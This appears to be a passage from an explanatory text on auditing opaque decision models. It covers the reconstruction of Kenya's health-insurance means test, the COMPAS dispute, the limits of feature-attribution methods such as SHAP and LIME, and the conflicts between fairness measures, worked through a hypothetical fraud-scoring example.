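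### Retraining from the original data: Kenya's health insurance

Anyone who has a model's training data and instructions can also copy it without querying it, by repeating the training. For ordinary linear regression, this should produce the same model, because normally only one set of weights fits the data best. Journalists used this approach to examine a model that sets health insurance premiums in Kenya.

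In October 2024 Kenya launched the Social Health Authority, which replaced an older hospital insurance fund. Informal workers, about 83% of the workforce, must pay it 2.75% of their income, but few have any record of what they earn. The authority therefore estimates income with a proxy means test, a model that predicts how well off a household is from facts such as its roofing material and whether it owns a radio. The government had published a formula in its official gazette in March 2024, but described the inputs only as "household-specific and individual-specific indicators".

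*Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the investigation, which the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored carried out with The Guardian and Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, also published the full method. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored used Kenya's access-to-information law to request the exact formula, variables and weights. The authority did not respond until the reporters complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to. In November 2025 it sent a ten-page document that listed the 43 variables, gave the formula and named the training data, a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. The document did not include the weights.

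The reporters obtained the survey from the national statistics bureau, including variables missing from the public files. The authority uses one model for urban households and another for rural ones, so the reporters split the data the same way. They fitted an ordinary linear regression to 80% of the households in each part and kept the other 20% for testing. The regressions predict the logarithm of consumption per person. Consumption is the value of the goods and services a household uses, and people tend to report it more accurately than income.

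The urban copy explained 66% of the variation in households' real consumption (an R² of 0.66), and the rural copy explained 46%. An academic working paper on the same data reported similar figures, and at least one of its writers had helped to develop the authority's system early on. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the copy.

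The reporters then compared the copy's predictions with the actual consumption of households in the test data. It overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. One elderly farmer and his wife said in the survey that they sometimes skipped meals. Under the model, they would pay more than 2.5 times what they should, in part because they had a covered toilet and a radio.

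This result probably does not depend much on the copy being exact. In a linear regression, the best straight line through a plot of predictions against true values has a slope equal to R². With an R² of 0.46, a rural household whose consumption is one unit below average on the model's scale gets a prediction that is, on average, only 0.46 units below. Any linear regression with a similar R² will therefore overestimate the consumption of the poorest and underestimate that of the richest, whatever its weights. The exact percentages in the result are less certain.

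Lighthouse Reports says the authority may have taken steps it didn't disclose, such as cleaning the data, filling in missing values or adjusting the predictions afterwards. Adjustment is probably the most important because it could have lowered premiums for the poor directly. The reporters also ran the copy on survey answers, whereas the real system relies largely on what people enter when they register. If people systematically misreport their circumstances, the errors could be different in practice. The investigation also didn't compare the test with other ways of setting premiums, so it can't show that an alternative would do better.

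The authority had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the model. According to The Elephant, IDinsight delivered its final assessment at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and "highly likely to miscalculate" what they should pay. It found that the survey contained too many middle-income households and predated several economic shocks. It proposed changes that it estimated improved predictions for low-income households by 7%, but it did not guarantee that the model would be better overall.

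The reporters built a second copy with these changes. It placed 47% of households in the correct income band, compared with 54% for the first copy. IDinsight told the reporters that improving the model's overall performance was outside the scope of its work. It is still unclear whether the authority adopted the changes. The document it sent a year later described the original model, but the reporters could not check which version was calculating premiums.

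The reporters also learned from interviews why the system was designed as it was, which no copy could have shown them. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, said the designers knew that they could classify either the poor or the rich more accurately, but not both. He said the government chose the rich because a rich person who pays too little will never report the mistake, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal.

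The authority did not answer the reporters' questions, but it defended the tool in public two days after the story appeared. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that the authority called the model equitable and said it protected low-income households. The authority also said that 92% of informal-sector households were assessed at 850 shillings a month or less, and promised to refine the tool as it collected more data. The 92% figure doesn't answer the criticism, because it would include a household that should pay the minimum of 300 shillings but is billed 850. The authority could give a better answer by publishing the weights, or by comparing a sample of real premiums with what those households consume.

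The scheme is still running. President William Ruto told parliament in November 2026 that it had 33.7 million registered members, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

### The dispute over COMPAS

The reporters in Kenya knew all the inputs and had the training data. The outside researchers who studied COMPAS lacked its training data and many of its inputs, and they have argued for years about what the score depends on.

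In 2016 the US newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. One of the two kinds of analysis in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with arrests over the next two years. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

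The other analysis was a surrogate. ProPublica fitted a regression that used race, age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests to predict whether a defendant scored above "low". With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. The regression used three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that the age bands made this second result unreliable. The argument starts from a guide by Northpointe, the vendor, which describes the score as a weighted sum. Age and age at first arrest can lower the score, and everything else can only raise it. At any age, then, the lowest score should belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one. If the guide is right, a plot of the lowest scores against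 age should be a straight line.

In the Broward County data, the lowest raw score at each age on the general COMPAS scale falls by 0.056 a year up to the age of about 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. On this curve, a 25-year-old scores about 0.83 higher than an otherwise identical 44-year-old, but ProPublica's regression treats them as the same age. Because race and age are correlated in the data, a regression that measures age this coarsely can attribute some of the effect of age to race.

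Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had a typical error of 0.524 with the defendant's race as an input and 0.533 without it. Three other methods gave similarly small differences. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

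The errors of around 0.5 show how much of the score neither version could explain. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drug use. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses. They also criticise Tan and colleagues, whose mimic model had the same gaps in its data. If age is correlated with the missing answers, the effect of those answers will appear in a copy as an effect of age.

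Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe also replied to Rudin, Wang and Coker. They wrote that the guide gave practitioners a "clearly informal description" and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. They added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). They answer that the "informal" description was an equation, and that the reply seemed to confirm that age enters the score nonlinearly. They also point out that the agency's access doesn't help the defendant, who learns only that the calculation is proprietary.

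Northpointe was right about some details. The reconstruction had counted charges, but COMPAS counts arrests. The pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer after Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Northpointe also objects to the common statement that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, saying that most of these describe a person's needs and do not predict risk. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26.

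The dispute weakens the claim that race itself raises the score. Rudin and colleagues found that models with and without race fit the available data almost equally well, though this doesn't show that the claim is false. The dispute doesn't affect ProPublica's error rates, which anyone can calculate from scores, arrests and race without knowing the formula.

### Copies that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

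The same thing can happen with any reconstruction. Suppose the vendor refuses to let the town send queries and provides a file of past claims instead. By chance, every claimant in the file who lives in the North handed in forms late, and nobody else did. The only scores in the file are 0.10 and 0.80, and very different formulas reproduce them perfectly:

| Formula | Neither (in file) | Both (in file) | Late forms only (not in file) | North only (not in file) |
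|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 + 0.70L | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 + 0.70D | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The vendor's model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

One copy ignores the address, and the other uses only the address. Both have an R² of 1 on the file, and more claims of the same two kinds would not help the town choose between them.

Real data are rarely this extreme, but correlated inputs cause a milder version of the problem. *Stealing Machine Learning Models* measured it by testing copies on realistic cases and on cases drawn at random from the whole range of possible inputs. After 1,112 queries, a copy of the small neural network disagreed with the original on 1.8% of the realistic cases and 5.7% of the random ones. The 43 variables in Kenya's model surely overlap, since a household with electricity is more likely to have a good roof. Small differences in how the authority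 prepared its data could therefore shift weight from one variable to another without changing most predictions much. The copy is good evidence of how the disclosed model treats households like those in the survey, but weaker evidence of how much owning a radio adds to a household's charge.

Even a copy that matches the original in every possible case would not reveal how the original works inside. The town's four queries recover all the scores, but the vendor's software might calculate them with a formula or look them up in a table.

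A copy can also match the original on most individual cases and still be wrong about the difference between two groups, because its errors may fall mainly on one of them. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a surrogate's agreement with the original language model rose steadily with the number of queries, but it took roughly 500 to 750 queries to reliably reproduce the gap between groups in how well the scores ranked people. According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), reconstruction is inefficient for this purpose because it uses queries to learn the model rather than to estimate the gap. *RECAST* (2026) describes a way to build copies from a few queries and counterfactual explanations, but notes that with so little access, the data do not determine where the original's boundary between yes and no lies.

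One way to deal with this is to examine all the copies that fit well instead of choosing one. Rudin and colleagues mention a study by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that did this for COMPAS. It considered every model in a certain class that approximated the score closely, and looked for the ones that depended most and least on race. For the town's file, the weight on the address could be anything from 0 to 0.70, even if the town considers only formulas that add up separate effects, none of which lowers the score. The town could narrow this range by asking the vendor to score one more claimant, with late forms and an address outside the North. The answer, 0.30, would rule out both copies in the table.

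## Whether an explanation is true to the model

The town can test a copy of the vendor's model by scoring one more claimant with both and comparing the answers. An attribution is harder to test because it depends on the choice of reference case as well as on the model. The claimant in the earlier example lives in the North, handed in forms late and scored 0.80. Compared with a reference case outside the North with no late forms, which scores 0.10, late forms got 0.30 and the address got 0.40.

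Now suppose the vendor picks a reference case that is also in the North but has no late forms, with a score of 0.40. Both people live in the same district, so the address can't account for any of the difference between their scores, and the explanation attributes the whole 0.40 difference to late forms. The district no longer appears in the explanation, even though the model hasn't changed.

Both attributions are correct. They answer different questions, and other reference cases answer others again:

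| Reference case | Its score | Share of L | Share of D | Why does the claimant score higher than... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0, D = 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | someone outside the North with no late forms? |
| L = 0, D = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | a neighbour with no late forms? |
| L = 1, D = 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | someone outside the North who was also late? |
| Average claimant | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.225 | claimants in general? |

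The last row assumes that the four kinds of claimant are equally common. It has the same starting score as the second row, so a reader who knows only that the explanation starts from 0.40 can't tell which reference the vendor used. If the vendor attributes the decision instead of the score, using the reference case in the North hides even more, because the town would investigate both people. There is then no difference to divide between the inputs, so both get zero.

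An average is a common choice of reference, and it can mislead in its own way. Ragodos and colleagues point out that SHAP measures what happens when an input differs from its mean. In a linear model that gives income a weight of w, the share of income is

w × (income − average income)

For someone with exactly average income, income therefore gets a share of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. For someone with below-average income, the share is negative even if a higher income raises the score. In simulations, Ragodos and colleagues found that the signs of SHAP and LIME values often failed to match the true direction of an input's effect, even when the true relationship was linear and the model predicted well.

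### Faithful, plausible, stable and useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It has two parts, which Ragodos and colleagues call soundness (whether what the explanation states is correct) and completeness (whether it covers all of the model's behaviour). The attribution with the reference case in the North is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the effect of the address.

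An explanation can be plausible, stable or useful without being faithful. It is plausible if people find it convincing. A letter giving late forms as the reason for a decision would probably seem more reasonable to the claimant than one giving the address, but that is no evidence of what the model relies on. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the random numbers used in training. It is useful if it helps somebody with a task.

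Plausible explanations can do harm. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites one experiment in which people were more likely to trust a clearly wrong model after seeing explanations of it. In another, the explanations people found most useful were also the ones they wrongly trusted.

Researchers can measure a surrogate's faithfulness by comparing its predictions with the black box's on the same cases. Attributions don't make predictions, so researchers can't check them this way, and nobody knows the correct shares for a complex model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) acknowledges this problem for saliency maps, which are attributions that highlight parts of an image.

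### Tests with randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that any explanation of a trained model should, at a minimum, change if someone destroys what the model has learned.

In their first test, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the layer nearest the output. After each step they recalculated the saliency maps and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals, for example by correlating the pixel rankings. They used the Inception network and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

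In the second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it was no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map after the researchers randomised every layer. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

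Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the researchers kept the sign of each share, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Without the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation. This has to do with the method's formula, which multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and its reference value. In a picture of a white digit on black, with black as the reference, every background pixel gets zero regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

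Later work partly revised these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the test images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. In a picture with a single object, even a random network may highlight that object, because there is little else to highlight.

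*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image classifier and reported that the maps changed considerably once the weights were random. A method that passes does not ignore the model, but the shares it assigns could still be wrong. The test matters less to a buyer who can only query the model. LIME and KernelSHAP calculate their numbers from the model's outputs, so a different model will normally give different numbers.

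### When methods disagree

Two methods can both depend on the model and still contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. 22 of them almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

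Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the proportion of the top k inputs that two explanations share. The town's first two reference cases apply the same method to the same person, but their feature agreement is 0 when k = 1 because one ranks the address first and the other ranks late forms first.

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants, with seven features each, and the models predicted whether COMPAS had rated each person high or low risk. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on credit data with 20 features, and worse again on news articles, where two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than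 one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches, but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

Two methods can disagree and both be right, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value describes the difference from a reference case. But people who have to act on an explanation still need to choose one. To study how they choose, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was shown and gradient times input in 7.0%. In about a third of cases, they gave a general reason for preferring the method, such as its theory or a more recent publication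 date. In another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better.

Intuition is a poor guide for a buyer looking for bias, because an explanation that reveals a model's reliance on race or address may look wrong. One participant, however, noticed that a method had given weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data.

Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's figure of 86% for practitioners who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

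*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This is an option for a developer but not for the buyer of a finished model. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake.

### When the vendor retrains

An explanation can change even if the method and the reference case stay the same. *Signal or noise?* tested attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but the average correlation between their attributions was only 0.52, and only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter.

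For example, in the town's file where late forms and a North address always occurred together, 0.10 + 0.70L and 0.10 + 0.70D fitted the scores equally well. If a training algorithm could arrive at either formula, an attribution would give the whole 0.70 to late forms after one training run and to the address after another, and each attribution would be faithful to its own model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated in such a way that different training runs rank them in opposite orders, no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and the same across runs. A faithful ranking has to change between runs, so one that stays the same must be wrong about at least one model. The only alternative is to declare a tie, which means giving up on ranking every input. The proof has been checked by computer in the Lean language.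 The researchers also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they examined.

Their remedy is to train many models, calculate SHAP values for each and take the average. With at least 25 models, the order of two inputs changed less than 1% of the time, although interchangeable inputs come out as ties. The average shows what a training procedure typically produces, but it is less useful to the town, which would buy one model and apply it to real claimants. An attribution that varies between training runs can still be accurate for that model. The town would have a problem later, when the vendor retrained the model and the explanation from the evaluation no longer described it.

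### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

A surrogate can match a model well on average and badly for one group. Suppose the town's four kinds of claimant are equally common, and the town uses the linear surrogate 0.05 + 0.30L + 0.40D to predict who will face an investigation. The surrogate is right about everyone in the North, but outside the North it wrongly flags everyone with late forms. Its accuracy is 75% overall, 100% in the North and 50% elsewhere.

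This also distorts the comparison between the districts. The model investigates everyone in the North and nobody outside, a gap of 100 percentage points. According to the surrogate, the town would investigate half of the people outside the North, and the gap would be 50 points. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that this follows a general rule:

surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error in group 1 − average error in group 2

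Error here means the surrogate's output minus the model's. With the North as group 1, the average error is 0 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, so the surrogate understates the gap between the groups by 0.5.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of explanations differs between groups of people. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, covering incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and checked how often an explanation's yes or no matched the model's. For a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, LIME's accuracy differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The difference was 2.4 points for logistic regression, which is much closer to LIME's own linear form. On the bar exam data, LIME was 21.4 points less accurate for the worst-served racial group than on average.

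These gaps don't necessarily distort a comparison between groups. In the income example, the average errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points because mistakes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. LIME would have estimated the difference in average outputs almost correctly while explaining many individual decisions badly for one sex.

SHAP had no accuracy gap when it used every input, because its shares are designed to add up to the model's output for each person. The totals would match whatever the individual shares meant. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

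Balagopalan and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the cases that a first surrogate got wrong. This narrowed LIME's gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of one or two points remained. Balancing the number of people from each group did little for decision-tree surrogates.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, investigated the causes with simulated data on 20,000 people. They varied one property of the data at a time and measured the difference in LIME's accuracy between two groups. The disadvantaged group's share of the training data made little difference, at most 1.6 points. The largest gap, 27.63 points, arose when an input was related to the outcome very differently in the two groups and the neural network was not given each person's group. When the network was given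 the group, the gap was 5.92 points.

That matters because a vendor may leave out a protected attribute to make its model look neutral. But the finding was less clear in real data. On the income dataset, in an experiment with equal numbers of men and women, the gap for neural networks was 6.7 points without sex as an input and 7.8 points with it.

The problem is still unsolved. In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard list a mismatch between explanation and model among the main sources of unfair explanations, and cite evidence that minorities systematically get worse ones. Balagopalan and colleagues, however, found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the smaller one. A buyer therefore has to measure a surrogate's accuracy separately for each group.

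### The impossibility theorem

Suppose an attribution uses a clearly stated reference case and an exact calculation. How much can anyone infer from it about the model's behaviour? Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the answer can be nothing at all. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, in the sense used for integrated gradients: the shares sum to the difference in output.
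- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of their shares.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

A variation on the town's model shows what goes wrong. Replace the yes/no input for late forms with the number of days late, and ignore the address for the moment. A claimant was ten days late, and the reference case was on time. Two possible models give these scores:

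| Days late | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 10 (claimant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Any complete method must give lateness a share of 0.40 in both models, since 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. But handing in the forms a day earlier would lower the claimant's score in model A and raise it in model B, and the attribution doesn't show this difference. Adding a separate effect for the address doesn't help, because linearity keeps the share of lateness at 0.40.

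The theorem puts this in terms of a test. Suppose an auditor uses an attribution to decide whether a model has a certain property near a given case, such as a score that rises with each day of delay. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it finds the property when it is there, and its specificity is the probability that it finds nothing when it is not. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers yes at random with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for the models that are hardest to tell apart, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

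sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The theorem requires a fairly rich class of possible models, in which a model can change its behaviour near the case and compensate elsewhere so that the shares stay the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, because an input's share divided by its distance from the reference always gives its weight. The theorem also requires inputs with many possible values, so it does not strictly apply to the town's original model, which has two yes/no inputs.

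The theorem proves that the attribution is uninformative for some models, but it doesn't establish how common those models are among real products.

Shapley values are both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem when they describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. The theorem also does not cover other ways of studying a model. Plain gradients, which are not complete, give the effect of a very small change. An auditor with query access can distinguish model A from model B by checking the output for someone who was nine days late. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because repeated queries aimed at a specific question can work better than many attribution methods.

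### Sound answers to narrower questions

Defenders of attribution methods can accept all of this and reply that the methods are sound for the questions they were designed to answer. Sarpong and Commey take roughly this view in their 2026 survey. They argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes an attribution also states the choices behind it, such as the reference case and what counts as a missing input.

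The reply answers some criticisms well. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model to correct another input. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes, and a model subtracts the weight of the clothes to predict a disease from body weight. The weight of the clothes is unrelated to the disease, but the model uses it. An attribution that gives it importance is faithful to the model, and misleads only those who read it as a statement about the disease.

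A checklist works less well against the theorem. People consult attributions to learn what would happen if an input changed, and a complete and linear attribution may not contain the answer, however carefully it is documented. A checklist also depends on readers understanding it. If the vendor reports attributions of 0.40 for late forms and 0 for the address, and adds that the reference case lives in the North, it has disclosed everything necessary, but a town official would still have to realise that comparing two people in the North can't reveal the effect of living there.

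With query access, the official can answer this question without the attribution by changing the claimant's address and running the model again. The score still falls to 0.30, whichever reference case the vendor prefers.

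## Whether a model is skewed, and what would show it

Changing the claimant's address shows the town that the model relies on where people live. To find out whether this skews the model against a particular group, the town has to sort claimants into groups and compare what happens to each.

Suppose the town has two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B, and that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the North. In each district, half of each group hand in their forms late. Ten percent of claims are fraudulent, whatever the claimant's group, district or punctuality. The vendor's model has no input for group membership.

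### Output gaps, error gaps and calibration

An output gap is a difference between groups in what the model returns. In the North, half of the claimants score 0.40 and half score 0.80, so the average is 0.60. Outside the North the scores are 0.10 and 0.30, and the average is 0.20. The averages for the two groups are therefore:

- Group A: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52
- Group B: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.28

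The gap in average scores is 0.24. The gap in decisions is larger, because the town would investigate everyone in the North and nobody else, or 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If the two percentages were equal, the decisions would have statistical parity, also called demographic parity. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a rule of thumb that US regulators use for hiring, under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If not being investigated counts as acceptance, group A's rate is only 25% of group B's.

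Even a perfect model would have an output gap if people in group A committed more fraud, because it would flag more of them. An error gap avoids this problem by comparing only people whose true situation is the same. The false positive rate is the proportion of honest claimants whom the town investigates, and the false negative rate is the proportion of fraudulent claimants whom it misses. In this example, the false positive rate would be 80% in group A and 20% in group B.

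Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter definition, which requires that 40% of the people in each group who score 0.40 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Among people scored by the vendor's model, the fraud rate is 10% at every score in both groups, so the model meets Chouldechova's definition but badly fails the stricter one.

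A related measure, predictive parity, requires that the people a model flags be equally likely to have the outcome in both groups. The vendor's model has this too:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Claimants investigated | 80% | 20% |
| Honest claimants investigated | 80% | 20% |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 20% | 80% |
| Investigated claims that are fraudulent | 10% | 10% |

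So the vendor could truthfully tell the town that an investigation is equally likely to uncover fraud in either group, even though honest people in group A are investigated four times as often as honest people in group B. The last row also shows that the town would find just as much fraud by picking claims at random. An attribution for a single claim would not reveal either of these facts.

### Why the measures conflict

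Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model usually can't meet three fairness conditions at once, so a buyer can't simply demand that it pass every test. The first condition is calibration within each group, in their strict sense. The other two are that the average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't.

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the proportion of its members who have the outcome. Let y be the average score of those members and x the average score of the rest. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal p:

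(1 − p)x + py = p, and so p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so p must be the same unless prediction is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. In every other case, at least one of the conditions fails. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The result holds for any way of assigning risk scores, including human judgement.

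Chouldechova derives a similar conflict for yes/no decisions from an equation that always holds:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the proportion of flagged people who have the outcome. Suppose that, unlike in the example so far, 20% of claims in group A were fraudulent and 10% in group B, and that a better model had a PPV of 50% and missed 40% of the fraud in both groups. The town would investigate 15% of honest claimants in group A but only 6.7% in group B. It could close this gap only by letting either the PPV or the share of fraud missed differ between the groups.

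The dispute over COMPAS was partly about whether unequal error rates show that a score is skewed. Chouldechova found that the score satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs in question. Because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, a score that satisfied predictive parity had to have some gap in error rates between the two groups.

The town's vendor cannot use the same defence, because fraud is equally common in groups A and B, which is one of the two exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Giving every claimant a score of 0.10 would satisfy all three conditions, although it would not help find fraud. The gap in error rates comes from the vendor's decision to score people by address.

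Where base rates differ, a buyer has to decide which gap matters most, and mathematics can't settle that. Chouldechova considers statistical parity suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, and stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept. For a benefits office, the false positive rate among honest claimants seems a sensible starting point, because an investigation burdens people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital that uses a score to hand out extra care would worry more about the sick patients the score misses.

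### Proxies and group membership

In the example, the address is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute the model is not given. Leaving out the protected attribute therefore doesn't prevent skew. Kusner and Loftus point out that removing every proxy as well may not be practical, because most data carry some trace of past bias. A person's number of previous offences, for example, partly reflects how the police have treated people like them.

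Suppose the town adds group membership to the list of inputs and calculates an attribution. Changing a claimant's group never changes the score, so membership gets a Shapley value of zero for every claimant. For the same reason, a counterfactual search would never find that a different group would have changed the result. Two people from different groups with the same punctuality and address would get identical explanations. The 0.40 for a North address is correct in both, but it contains no information about who lives there.

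The exception is a version of SHAP that keeps the links between inputs. In this version, knowing only that a claimant belongs to group A raises their expected score from 0.40, the average for all claimants, to 0.52. For the claimant in group A with late forms and a North address, it attributes 0.18 to late forms, 0.155 to the address and 0.065 to group membership. The 0.065 for membership is a hint of the skew, but to calculate it the analyst needs to know which group each claimant belongs to. An analyst who has that information can compare the group averages directly and find the actual gap of 0.24.

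Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, found the same weakness in partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input changes. They simulated 2,000 job seekers whose experience grew with age at different rates for the two genders. One of their models predicted interviews from experience alone. Because gender isn't an input, its plot can show only that more experience helps, and misses gender's effect on how much experience people have. In the simulated training data, being older also helped one gender get an interview and hurt the other. A single curve averages over such opposite effects and can hide them, so the researchers also drew separate curves.

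### When the averages are equal

A model can also use group membership and still give both groups the same average score. Suppose the vendor notices the gap and adjusts the model by subtracting 0.10 from every score in group A and adding 0.14 to every score in group B, so that both groups average 0.42. Group membership is now an input, and relative to a reference case in group B, its attribution is −0.24 for everyone in group A. If the town judged skew by the attribution to membership, it would pass the original model and fail the adjusted one, the reverse of what it would conclude by comparing average scores.

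The equal averages hide a further problem. The town would still investigate claims that score 0.35 or above:

| Late forms (L) | North district (D) | Adjusted score in A | Adjusted score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

In group A it would investigate only people in the North with late forms, who make up 40% of the group. In group B it would investigate everyone except people outside the North whose forms were on time, or 60% of the group. The gap in decisions has shrunk from 60 points to 20 and changed direction. The town therefore has to measure the gap in whatever it will act on, and average scores may be a poor guide to that gap.

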